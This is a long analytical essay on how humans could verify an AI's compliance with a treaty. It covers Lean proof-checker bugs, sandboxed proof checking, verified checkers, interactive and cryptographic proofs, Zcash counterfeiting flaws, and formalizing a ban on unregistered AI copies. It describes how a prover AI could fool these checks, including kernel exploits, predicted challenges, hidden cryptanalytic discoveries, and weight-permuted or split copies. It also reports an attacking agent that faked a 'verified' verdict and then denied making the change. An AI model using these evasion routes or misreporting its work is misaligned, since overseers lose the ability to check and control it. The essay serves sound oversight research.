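Lean's checkers have more in common than the students' programs did. Lean4lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the July bug too, because its code for handling these type definitions was ported from the official kernel. Even a checker written from scratch has to agree with the official kernel on what counts as a proof. Thomas, a Lean programmer who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, would like a mathematical specification of Lean's rules to replace "whatever the kernel accepts". Without one, somebody who copies the kernel's behaviour may also copy its mistakes.

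The bug behind the Collatz disproof was one of several. From July 22 to September 14, Lean's developers released repairs for eight soundness bugs, all found with AI help. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol with finding the first, three days before Kumar published his disproof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found six of the others with OpenAI's own models. One model's failure to break the checker is therefore weak evidence that the next model will fail, and even weaker evidence that a superintelligence will.

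The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes two of Selsam's findings that show when a second checker helps. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it treated A and C as equal without comparing them. But the kernel's equality test misses some equalities, so its result for A and C could depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. An OpenAI agent turned this into two exploits, and nanoda rejected both.

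The other bug was in how the kernel decides whether an expression is a logical statement or ordinary data. When the kernel couldn't work out the expression's type, it treated the answer as "no" and skipped a safety check, although it should have rejected the expression. nanoda also accepted the bogus proof. The developers believe lean4lean does not have this bug. So within two months of Kumar's disproof, one bug had apparently also occurred in two separately written checkers, which was the harder event de Moura had described in March.

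Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post on the Collatz case, cites soundness bugs found in Isabelle and many other proof assistants as a reason not to gloat. An unusual number of people are trying to break Lean, so its record may look worse than that of a less heavily attacked system.

### What comparator leaves to trust

A Lean file is a program as well as a proof, and Lean runs parts of it while building the proof. A hostile author can redefine the word "theorem", so a reader sees one statement and the kernel receives another. The author's code can also write to the disk and replace Lean. Lean's developers therefore offer comparator, a tool for judging proofs from people who may be cheating. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

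The tool's documentation, Reservoir's *Comparator*, describes the procedure:

1. The verifier writes a challenge file with the statement and leaves the proof blank. The prover sends a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
2. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed environment that stops the prover's code from changing the rest of the computer. It exports the result as plain data, which cannot run.
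3. Outside the sandbox, comparator tests whether the statement and every definition it uses match the challenge, and whether the proof uses only permitted axioms.
4. It passes the proof to Lean's kernel and, if the verifier wishes, to nanoda as well.

According to the manual, the verifier must still assume that Lean's logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that the person who wrote the challenge made no mistake. The last assumption can easily be false. In December 2026, Karazoupis got six kernel checks to accept a statement that only looked like Goldbach's conjecture (*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*).

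According to Reservoir, the libraries that the challenge imports, the operating system and the hardware must also be trustworthy. The verifier must never have built the prover's file on the same machine before, because the file could have altered the challenge so that a different theorem counts as the right one.

Comparator didn't protect against the July bug because it only controls what reaches the kernel, and Kumar's file exploited how the kernel handled what it received. With nanoda turned on, only one of Lean's kernel and nanoda has to be correct, but neither was correct for anyone using the week-old version of nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) urged everyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

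Frequent updates would be awkward for a treaty. Lean had five releases between late July and mid-October that changed its kernels or its tools for rechecking proofs. If the treaty fixes one version of the checker, the AI can exploit every bug discovered afterwards. Updating every few weeks would require experts to examine new code each time, and would give whoever decides what goes into an update power over the verdict.

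The humans can keep the old proofs and check them again. They could rerun July's file in September, and a rejection might reveal that the AI had cheated. A building inspection cannot be repeated so exactly. By September, though, the AI would have used the computing budget that the July proof released, so late discovery deters it only if the humans can still impose a penalty.

People don't always use the protection available. About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' blog post from November, argues that such code is an important signal, but AI-written code needs extra tests first. Nobody had systematically run those tests on OpenAI's manuscripts.

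Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet $256 on whether comparator and human experts will both be fooled within a year. Max wins if someone publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, but the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. He expects this because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has repeatedly produced models that cheat, so a model rewarded for getting proofs past Lean may learn to exploit bugs in Lean.

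Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks the community will notice. To go unnoticed, an exploit has to look normal however people examine it, and most don't. For instance, if someone writes the bad definition from the Collatz file as ordinary Lean code, the front end reports an error. Comparator's export also gives experts a file they can study without running the attacker's code. His argument is persuasive for a short exploit that experts have reason to suspect. He concedes that an exploit inside a very large proof would be harder to notice, since language models can produce 100 million lines of code. The AI in a treaty chooses the length of its proof, so the humans would be wise to limit it.

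### Checkers that come with a proof

If people can prove programs correct, they can prove a checker correct too, since it is also a program. Carneiro began doing this with lean4lean, which in 2024 was the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one, and proved parts of it correct. It ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. The proof did not yet cover the type definitions behind the July bug, and de Moura writes that finishing that part would have exposed the bug. This is encouraging for the method, but it also shows that a partial proof guarantees little about the parts it doesn't cover.

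By October 2026, Lean had a checker with a complete consistency proof. Claude wrote the checker, con-leche, and its proof under Breitner's close supervision (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, that collection has a model in set theory. A collection containing a proof of False has no such model, so con-leche cannot accept one, provided that the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. Under those conditions, the proof rules out a whole class of bugs, those caused by programming mistakes in the checker. Con-leche can still check Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

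This reasoning is circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If Claude had exploited an unknown bug in the official kernel, the theorem might be false. But the humans now depend on the official kernel only for one fixed proof about a checker, not for every proof the AI sends. They can study that proof for years and recheck it whenever someone repairs a kernel or writes a new one. They could also choose a checker whose correctness proof was finished before the treaty's AI existed, so that this AI could not have tampered with it.

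Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write programs and proofs but never the checker. Con-leche breaks this rule because AI models wrote it, and the proof about con-leche is meant to make up for that. This is reasonable when the AI that wrote the checker has no stake in the results. In a treaty, the prover has an obvious stake, and it may be a descendant of the models that wrote the checker. The humans would need a way to check the proof about con-leche without using any tool those models had built.

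### The compiler and the runtime

Con-leche's theorem is about its source code, but a computer runs machine instructions, which another program, the compiler, produces from that code. The instructions also rely on a runtime, ready-made code that manages memory and handles very large numbers, among other things. *Type Checking in Lean 4* makes the same point about any outside checker: its users still trust Lean's logic, the checker's developers, and the compiler or interpreter for the language the checker is written in.

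One of the bugs that Selsam reported was in Lean's runtime, which counts how many places in a program use each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The counter had 32 bits, so it returned to zero after about four billion uses. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to produce a proof of False. Even a kernel with flawless source code would have been vulnerable on this runtime, but checkers built without it were unaffected. The same release made Lean refuse old versions of GMP, a widely used library for large numbers, because their bugs could lead to unsound results in rare cases.

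The security company Trail of Bits found another way to bypass the kernel. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying its usual blue ticks beside a few nonsensical lines presented as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was in a function that cuts pieces out of text. The researchers came across it while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method.

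Lean also lets a proof rely on the compiler by design. An author can run a long calculation as compiled code and have the kernel accept the result without checking it. This is fast, but the proof then depends on the compiler and on every hand-written replacement for a standard function. The Lean Language Reference notes that comparator cannot check such proofs. A treaty should forbid them, and a verifier can spot them by the special axiom they carry.

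Reading source code can't reveal a back door that the compiler adds. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that adds a back door to the login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the same behavior to that version. The back door survives even though it appears in neither program's source code.

One defence is to use two compilers. Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both compilers or runtimes. This is a good argument about accidental bugs, but a second compiler would be less of an obstacle to an intruder who could alter both compilers, or the proof that links the two programs. Con-ron also offers no protection against an error in the checking method,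 since both programs use it.

Another defence is to prove the compiler correct. The designers of the programming language CakeML did this with a theorem that connects the source code to the machine code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* mentions a checker called cake_lpr whose guarantee extends to machine code in this way. It was about eight times slower than that paper's own fast checker, which depends on an ordinary Rust compiler, but the slowdown matters little for a verdict that humans need four times a year. Humans would still have to trust the processor that executes the machine code.

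### Philipp's zero-trust system

In November 2026, Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet made the most thorough attempt so far to shrink the trusted base, with the system that *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* describes. A human reviewed about 2,500 lines of specifications in the proof assistant Isabelle, plus a line-by-line copy of similar length for a second tool. AI agents wrote more than 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and no human reviewed their code or proofs.

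Philipp focused on solvers, the programs that many verification tools use to search for counterexamples. Anyone can test a counterexample that a solver finds, but a result of "unsatisfiable", meaning that none exists, comes with nothing to check, and solvers sometimes return it wrongly. His system therefore requires a certificate, a list of small steps that a checker can follow without searching.

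A small example has four conditions: "*x* or *y*", "*x* or not *y*", "not *x* or *y*", and "not *x* or not *y*". The certificate needs only two steps. If *x* is false, the first condition forces *y* to be true and the second fails, so *x* must be true. But then the third condition forces *y* to be true and the fourth fails, so no choice of *x* and *y* satisfies all four. Real certificates follow the same pattern and can run to several gigabytes.

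Most kinds of certificate have two checkers, both with proofs of soundness. Isabelle generates one, and the other is a fast Rust program that the agents verified with a tool called Verus. The two use different compilers, so a single compiler bug should affect only one. Certificates for bit-level and floating-point arithmetic have just one checker.

Verus relies on a solver, z3, which would have put a solver back in the trusted base. Philipp therefore had the system certify z3's answers too, and it did so for all 3,726 queries that Verus made about 20 pieces of software, including the three Rust checkers. The two main checkers both accepted 3,710 answers, and the checker for bit-level arithmetic accepted the other 16. The 17 pieces of software besides the checkers were the project's own examples, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well the system would work on other people's code.

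Everything that must still be trusted is listed in a trust manifest, which is published with every result. The manifest names the Isabelle kernel, the compilers, the part of Verus that translates programs into queries, the code that reads input files, the code that prints the verdict, and the specifications. A treaty could use the same format. The humans would then know before signing which components they were agreeing to rely on, and any change to the list would be visible.

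Philipp then planted defects to see whether the system would pass a false claim. The checkers rejected every false certificate. The tools that were supposed to keep the agents honest leaked in six places:

- Agents could not change an approved specification with an editor, but they could with ordinary shell commands.
- A scanner that searched for forbidden shortcuts in proofs missed one in a file with an unexpected extension.
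- The same scanner missed another shortcut because it was split across two lines.
- Tests that tested nothing counted as passed.
- A check on the translation into solver queries worked well, but nothing forced anyone to run it.
- A small change to the code that prints the verdict made it print "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected.

Philipp considers the last leak the most significant. An AI agent he had instructed to attack the system devised it, and reported that it had created nothing. The checker correctly rejected the proof, but a person reading the screen would have thought it had been accepted. His first repair did not stop two further variants. The later repairs stop every defect he planted, but he points out that this is no evidence about attacks nobody has thought of.

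Some of the most worrying errors occurred when programs read the same text differently. In one case, the programs that validated and certified a query split a specially written symbol in different ways, so the system approved a false claim. The agents' own tests had all passed, and a separate reviewing agent found the problem. Outside the system, Philipp found that drat-trim, a popular checker, treats a number with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it reads 010 as 8. Because of this misreading, it accepted a "proof" that a solvable problem has no solution. A new solver, Sundance, produced a correct proof about a different problem from the one in its input file. In a treaty, someone must therefore ensure that the checker reads the same specification that the humans approved.

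Soundness also protects only the humans, by ensuring that the checker accepts nothing false. A checker could reject valid proofs whenever its input contained a secret trigger and still satisfy Philipp's soundness theorem. In a treaty, whoever planted such a trigger could make an honest AI appear to have failed to prove its compliance. To rule this out, the humans would need a second theorem showing that the checker accepts every valid proof up to an agreed size.

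Two limits matter more for a treaty than for Philipp's purposes. Nearly all of his agents used the same model, so a blind spot in that model could affect the specification, the code and the review together. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards assumed to be independent. Philipp cites Knight and Leveson here and suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair. His system also does not consider attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the machine that builds the software. That boundary is sensible for agents that may cut corners to get a passing grade, but a superintelligence that could not fool the checkers would have good reason to attack those parts instead.

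## Short cryptographic proofs: Zcash and the limits assumed of the prover

Formal proofs can be impractically long. Certificates like Philipp's can run to gigabytes, and a line-by-line proof about everything an AI computed in a quarter would be far longer. Cryptographers can replace such a proof with a file of a few hundred bytes that an ordinary computer checks in a fraction of a second. The cryptocurrency Zcash has used such files since 2016 to stop people from creating money for themselves. But a file that "proves" a false statement usually exists, and the verifier relies on the prover being unable to find it.

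### Three things called proofs

Formal proofs don't require us to assume any limit on the prover's power, as long as the axioms are consistent and the checker is sound. The verifier doesn't need secrets either, so the humans can publish the axioms, the checker and the proof.

An interactive proof, such as the colour-blind verifier's test with the two wallets, also works against a prover with unlimited computing power, because that power doesn't help it guess a fair coin toss. But the verifier must keep some things secret for a short time. The prover must not see whether she swapped the wallets, and in longer protocols it must not learn a challenge before sending the message that the challenge tests.

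A cryptographic argument is a file too short to contain the evidence for what it claims. In most designs, someone with unlimited time could try every file of that length and find one that makes the checker accept a false statement. The argument is sound only if the prover has no faster way to find such a file, which usually means that it cannot solve some mathematical problem, such as computing a private key from its public key. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls the similar assumptions behind public-key encryption shaky. Some arguments also require that nobody keep a secret created when the system was set up.

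### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues devised around 1990, lets a weak verifier check a sum that has far too many terms for the verifier to add up. The protocol can also be used to check long calculations, because computer scientists can turn a claim about a calculation into a claim that the values of some polynomial add up to a certain number.

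Suppose the prover claims that the values of the polynomial g(*x*, *y*) = 2*x*² + *xy* + 3*y* add up to 11 when *x* and *y* each run through 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 3, 2 and 6, so the claim is true, but the verifier in this example can't add four numbers. Both sides calculate on a clock with 101 hours, where 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. Mathematicians call such a number system a field.

1. The prover adds up over *y*, leaves *x* open, and sends the result, 4*x*² + *x* + 3. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 8, add up to 11.
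2. She picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 4, and sends it. The prover's polynomial equals 71 there, so the prover must now show that g(4, 0) + g(4, 1) = 71.
3. The prover sends 7*y* + 32. Its values at 0 and 1 are 32 and 39, which add up to 71.
4. She picks a second random number, say 6, where the prover's polynomial equals 74. She works out g(4, 6) herself, also gets 74, and accepts.

Each round removes one variable. A polynomial with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> values to add up, but the verifier only checks 100 short polynomials and calculates one value of g.

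Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 12. The true polynomial in step 1 would expose the lie, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 4*x*² + 2*x* + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12. Two different polynomials of degree 2 can agree at no more than two points, and these two agree only at 0. If the verifier picks 4, the false polynomial gives 75 instead of 71, and the prover has a new false claim to defend. In the last step, she compares the prover's value with one she calculated herself. The prover escapes detection only if, in some step, she picks a number at which its false polynomial agrees with the true one.

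The chance of this is at most the degree divided by the size of the field in each round, so over the whole protocol it is at most

(variables × degree) ÷ field size.

In the example, this bound is 4 ÷ 101, or about 4%. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2<sup>127</sup> elements, it is 300 ÷ 2<sup>127</sup>, or about 2<sup>−119</sup>, which is less than one chance in 10<sup>35</sup>. The bound doesn't depend on the prover's intelligence or computing power, because two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points.

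It does depend on the prover not knowing the challenges. A prover who knew that the first challenge would be 4 could send 4*x*² + 73*x* + 18. At 0 and 1 this gives 18 and 95, which add up to 113, or 12 on the 101-hour clock, so the false claim passes the first check. At 4 it gives 374, which is 71 on the clock, the true value. The prover can then answer every later question honestly, and the verifier accepts a false sum.

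The humans in a treaty would therefore have to protect their random numbers. Most software produces them by stretching a short random seed, and a strong enough prover might predict the rest from the first few, so the check would again rely on assuming a limit on the prover's power. The humans can avoid this by rolling dice. A challenge of 127 bits takes about 50 rolls, so the whole check takes about 5,000, which is tedious but possible four times a year. They must roll the dice for each round only after the AI's message for that round has arrived. If their computer crashes and restarts from a backup that contains the old random numbers, the AI knows the challenges in advance.

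The verifier's own calculation in the last step can also bring back the assumption about the prover's limits. If the claim is about three months of activity logs, she needs the logs to do that calculation. The AI could keep the logs and send only a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, but an AI that can find two sets of logs with the same hash could then switch between them. The check therefore relies on the AI being unable to find two such sets, which makes it a cryptographic argument even though the humans still roll dice.

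### Fiat–Shamir: replacing the verifier with a hash function

An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part, because someone who reads the record later can't tell whether the two sides agreed on the challenges beforehand. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published a solution. The prover feeds everything it has sent so far into a hash function, a public procedure with random-looking output, and uses the output as the next challenge. The prover can then write the whole exchange into one file for anyone to check.

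But now the prover produces its own challenges. It can't choose them directly, because changing the challenge means changing the message, but it can try as many messages as it likes in private, whereas in a live session the humans would see every failed attempt. Blind retrying is hopeless at odds of 2<sup>−119</sup>, so the main danger is that the prover finds some pattern in the hash function. Security proofs for the method usually assume that no such pattern exists by treating the hash function as perfectly random, although it is a short public program.

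In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a protocol built on sum-check that is sound when a real verifier chooses the challenges. Once a hash function replaced the verifier, they could prove a false statement about a program's output, whichever hash function the designers picked. Roughly, they chose a program that computes the hash function. It can therefore work out the challenges as it runs and arrange its results to fit them, as the prover who knew about the 4 arranged its polynomial. Green (2025), in *How to prove false statements part 2*, takes the result as a warning that idealised hash functions can give people confidence in schemes that are insecure in the real world.

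Schneier writes in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* that the result rules out a general proof that the method is secure, but he doesn't expect practical attacks because the programs involved are highly contrived. That is reassuring when honest engineers write the program and someone else proves that it ran correctly, but less so under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, in which AI systems also write the programs, so the prover could contrive one. The attack doesn't work on the interactive version, because a program can't compute random challenges that the verifier hasn't chosen yet.

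### The Zcash ceremony of 2016

Zcash hides who pays whom and how much. Each hidden payment carries a short cryptographic argument that the payer had the money. The version launched in October 2016 needed public parameters, a large file that everyone used to make and check these arguments. In outline, the file contains a random challenge, chosen once for all payments. The challenge is disguised so that provers can calculate with it but not read it, because anyone who learned it could make a valid-looking argument for money they didn't have.

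Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* compares making the parameters to creating a pair of keys, keeping the public one and destroying the private one. The company, which developed Zcash, called the private key "the toxic waste". Anyone who had it could have counterfeited Zcash but could not have stolen other people's coins or seen their payments.

Six people in six places each made one piece of the key, so that the whole key would never exist. They included Zooko Wilcox, the company's head; an employee of the security firm NCC Group; and Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had been sceptical of the plan. During the ceremony Wilcox referred to three of the six, including Todd, by made-up names so that an eavesdropper would not learn who they were. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its wireless parts before switching it on, and never connected it to a network.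 Messages reached it on write-once DVDs, which left a record of everything that had gone in. Afterwards the participants were to delete their pieces. A counterfeiter would have needed all six pieces, so one honest and careful participant was enough to prevent the key from being assembled.

The participants could not prove any of this to outsiders. Wilcox conceded that all six could have staged the event and its video footage like a magic trick while secretly copying the pieces. He had picked people he trusted, and he asked others to trust his choice or wait for further safeguards. Todd later gave a talk on the ceremony titled *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*.

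Even a perfect ceremony may not be enough against a superintelligent prover. The ceremony stops people from keeping the secret, but the public parameters still encode it. An AI that could work out private keys from public ones could recover the secret from those parameters, even if no participant had been careless.

### The counterfeiting flaw of 2018

On March 1, 2018, the company's cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found that anyone could have counterfeited Zcash without the toxic waste. The flaw was in BCTV14, the published 2014 design that Zcash used. Gabizon (2019) explains in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that the design's parameters included some unnecessary elements that should have stayed secret. Anyone with a valid proof of one statement could use these elements to turn it into an acceptable proof of any other statement of the same kind. The flaw had gone unnoticed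 through review and about four years of use and study.

Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, had reported an earlier flaw in this family of designs. The flaw affected papers at six academic conferences. Repairing it required different trade-offs, so the speeds those papers reported were inaccurate to some degree.

The company had published the record of the 2016 ceremony so that outsiders could check the ceremony, but the record contained the dangerous elements. The company took it down and, according to Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019), pretended to have deleted it by accident. It later rebuilt the record from the participants' DVDs.

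SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that only four people knew about the flaw until an upgrade called Sapling fixed it on October 28, 2018. The public learned of it in February 2019. Secrecy was reasonable, because an announcement would have shown thieves how to exploit the flaw before the fix was ready. Two other currencies, Horizen and Komodo, had used parameters from the same ceremony, and Fortune (2019) found that some projects still appeared vulnerable after the announcement. If the humans in a treaty found such a flaw, they would face the same choice about secrecy, but the AI they most need to keep it from may already know about it.

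Sapling used a different design, which still needed secret parameters and so another ceremony. Electric Coin Company's *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* explains that any number of people could join, and that one honest participant was again enough. Coin Bureau's *What is the ZCash Ceremony?* reports that about 90 people and organisations took part. Corrupting 90 participants is harder than corrupting six, but the 2018 flaw had nothing to do with the number of participants. Users also need to receive the right parameters. According to *Trusted setup ceremonies*, a guide to the Zcash code, many wallets check them against three fingerprints written into one source file, so an intruder who changed that file could undo the ceremony's protection.

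### Orchard: no secret parameters, and another flaw

In May 2022 Zcash opened Orchard, a new pool of hidden money. Its proof system, Halo 2, has no secret parameters, so nobody had to trust a ceremony any more. On May 29, 2026, the security engineer Taylor Hornby found that anyone could have created unlimited counterfeit money in Orchard since the day it opened. He was using Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before, and with its help he wrote a complete attack and ran it successfully on a private test network.

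An argument of this kind proves that certain numbers satisfy a list of equations, called a circuit. In Orchard, the equations are supposed to hold only for valid payments. One part of the circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve. According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), this part lacked the equation requiring that point to match the one in the payment. A cheat could use a different point and still satisfy every equation, so Halo 2 could certify a counterfeit payment while working exactly as intended.

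Developers deployed an emergency fix within days and a permanent one on June 3. Nobody can tell from the cryptography whether anyone used the flaw before then, because Orchard hides the amounts. Electric Coin Company had warned of this danger in its account of the 2016 ceremony. It recalled a Bitcoin bug that let someone create 184 billion coins, which people noticed because all Bitcoin payments are public.

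*The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) nevertheless considers it unlikely that anyone had used the flaw. It had escaped some of the world's best cryptographers for years, Hornby had new AI tools and was looking for exactly this kind of bug, and few other people could have found it. This is a decent argument for Zcash, but in a treaty the difficulty of finding a flaw would be a reason for concern, since the prover would be the party most likely to find it first.

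Wilcox and colleagues propose to move the money from Orchard into a new pool and count it on the way, so that no more can leave Orchard than entered it and users don't have to rely on the group's judgement. One reader objected that a counterfeiter could move fake coins before the owners moved real ones. The count would still limit the damage, even if nobody knew how the counterfeiter had cheated. A treaty could use similar checks on totals, such as comparing the electricity a site draws with the computing the AI reports, but hidden running copies of the AI may be harder to count than coins.

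zkSecurity describes how Google researchers used their company's Gemini model to find another bug, this one in a paper on short arguments. Wilcox's group is starting a project to prove formally that Orchard's circuit has no more such bugs. That is a sensible repair, and it will make the short proofs depend on a formal proof and on a specification of what counts as a valid payment.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026

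Exploiting the two Zcash flaws did not require solving a hard mathematical problem, but in 2026 AI models began to make progress on such problems. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. On November 30, Anthropic published an attack on some cryptography based on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten systems in use.

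The December 5 announcement concerned other discoveries. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by mid-2027.

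The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. That is prudent, but it means treaty designers can't tell which cryptographic arguments to avoid. For example, all of Zcash's proof systems rest on elliptic curves, and outsiders don't know whether the discoveries affect those. The bigger worry for a treaty is that an AI that wanted to forge a proof would keep such a discovery secret, whereas these two companies had every reason to report theirs.

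Goldwasser, who helped invent interactive proofs in the 1980s, doesn't think cryptography is crumbling. She thinks confidence in it should come from systems that survive attacks and change in response to new discoveries. Otto (2026) similarly concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to switch algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them. This is good advice where many researchers look for weaknesses and publish them. But the humans in a treaty can switch only after they learn of a weakness, and by then the AI may have been using it for several quarters.

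Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, recommends having alternatives ready that use only hash functions, arguing that these have fewer patterns for an AI to exploit than lattices do. He heads StarkWare and co-invented STARKs, which are arguments built on hash functions, so he has an interest in the answer. He also co-wrote BCTV14. His reasoning is still plausible, and STARKs need no secret parameters, but the claim that hash functions have fewer patterns is a judgement based on what attackers have found so far.

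Treaty designers could require two arguments based on different problems, so that the AI would have to solve both to prove a false statement. This would not have helped with Orchard, where both arguments would have used the same incomplete list of equations. One discovery could also defeat every argument at once. In the week before the statement, rumours spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). This is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes and came with a fast method, a prover could find a file that the verifier would accept for a false statement, because such a file is easy to check. The bound for sum-check would stay at 2<sup>−119</sup>.

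### Doing without short proofs

A treaty should therefore not release the AI's computing budget based on a cryptographic argument alone. Where the clause has an invariant, as the register clause does, a formal proof is better because the humans can keep it and recheck it with every new checker. Once somebody has shown how to solve the problem behind a cryptographic argument, rechecking an old argument proves nothing unless the prover could not yet solve that problem when it made the argument. The humans can't tell when a superintelligence privately discovered a solution.

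Interactive proofs suit claims about very long calculations, such as those covering a quarter's worth of logs. They are also surprisingly short. In the sum-check with 100 variables, the prover sends four 16-byte numbers in each round, or about 6,400 bytes in total. Zcash's arguments are smaller still, but the difference hardly matters to people who check four times a year.

The humans would mainly give up convenience. Every government that wants to be sure would have to hold its own session with the AI or send someone to watch the dice being rolled. Someone would also have to collect and guard the logs, because the AI can't be allowed to replace them with a hash. In Zcash, by contrast, thousands of computers that have never exchanged a message with the payer can check the same file.

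Secrecy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to design interactive proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true. In some of these designs, the prover cannot cheat however powerful it is, and only the secrecy depends on a hard problem, which the verifier must be unable to solve. This suits a treaty in which the humans are the verifiers, since they are the weaker party. The AI, or the company that runs it, would bear the risk that some other AI solves the problem and reads the hidden data.

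Short cryptographic arguments are hardest to replace when a machine needs permission many times a second or has no live connection to a verifier. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser could wait for an interactive proof, with random challenges from a verifier, before each order, but a chip that requires a proof before running each program could not. The designers of such a chip could have the AI formally prove a general rule once, so that the chip only has to check that each program falls under it. If they use a cryptographic argument instead, the chip is secure only as long as the AI cannot solve the computational problem on which the argument relies.

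## Whether the formal clause says what the treaty says

Formal proofs, interactive proofs and cryptographic arguments all establish a statement that somebody wrote down beforehand. In the treaty, that statement is a formula meant to express the sentence the signatories agreed to: *the AI shall run no copy of itself on a machine outside the public register.* Even if the AI has proved the formula, the humans still have to judge whether the formula forbids what they meant to forbid.

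A proof can't establish that a formal clause matches what the humans meant, because what they meant is not a formal statement. They could express their intentions in a second, more careful formula and have the AI prove that the clause is equivalent to it, but they would then have to judge whether the second formula matches what they meant. Sometimes the signatories had no shared intention for a formula to match. If nobody at the negotiations thought about a copy of the AI divided among a thousand phones, for example, they had no shared view of whether it is a breach.

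Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. That problem is to tell, for any given program, whether it will ever stop, and no program can solve it. Their theorem rules out an automatic translator that is guaranteed to get every text right. It matters less for a treaty with a few dozen clauses, because a committee can debate each one for months.

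### Writing the register clause as a formula

The clause has a simple logical skeleton:

*For every time t, program p and machine m: if p is a copy of the AI and m runs p at time t, then m is on the register at time t.*

In symbols this is ∀*t* ∀*p* ∀*m* (Copy(*p*) ∧ Runs(*m*, *p*, *t*) → Registered(*m*, *t*)). Few signatories would object to it, because it doesn't yet define "copy", "run" or "machine", and those definitions determine what the AI may do.

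Today's AI models consist mostly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The simplest definition of a copy is therefore a program whose weights equal the AI's, but this would let the AI change one weight in the last decimal place and run the result anywhere. Allowing up to 1% of the weights to differ doesn't help much, because the units in a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Anyone can shuffle them together with their connections, and the network will give exactly the same answers even though nearly every weight is in a different place.

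The drafters could instead define a copy by its behaviour, as any program that answers every possible question as the AI does. The clause would then mean that every program on an unregistered machine answers at least one question differently from the AI. This has the same form as the promise to answer every inspection request eventually, so consistent axioms could prove it even if it were false. A fixed list of 10,000 test questions avoids this problem but can misclassify programs. Suppose a program counts as a copy if it matches the AI on 99% of them. To evade this test, the AI could train an imitation that gives different answers to 200 of the questions and matches it on everything else. A plain table of the AI's answers to the 10,000 questions, however, would count as a copy.

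Another definition, based on descent, counts a program as a copy if somebody used the AI's weights or answers to make it. This covers the imitation, but also any model that learned from web pages the AI wrote, which might soon be most models. It also permits the AI to train a twin from scratch with the original recipe and data, using none of its own weights or answers, which the signatories would not want.

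"Run" is no easier to define. Suppose a machine runs a program if it holds the whole program in memory and executes it. Companies already divide large models among many machines, so the AI could put half its layers on one unregistered computer and half on another, and neither would be running a copy under this definition. The clause therefore has to cover groups of machines. It also has to cover a period of time, because a single computer could load one layer, do the calculation, delete the layer and load the next, without holding more than a small part of the AI at once. If the period is 24 hours, the clause would not cover an AI that takes 25 hours to produce each answer this way.

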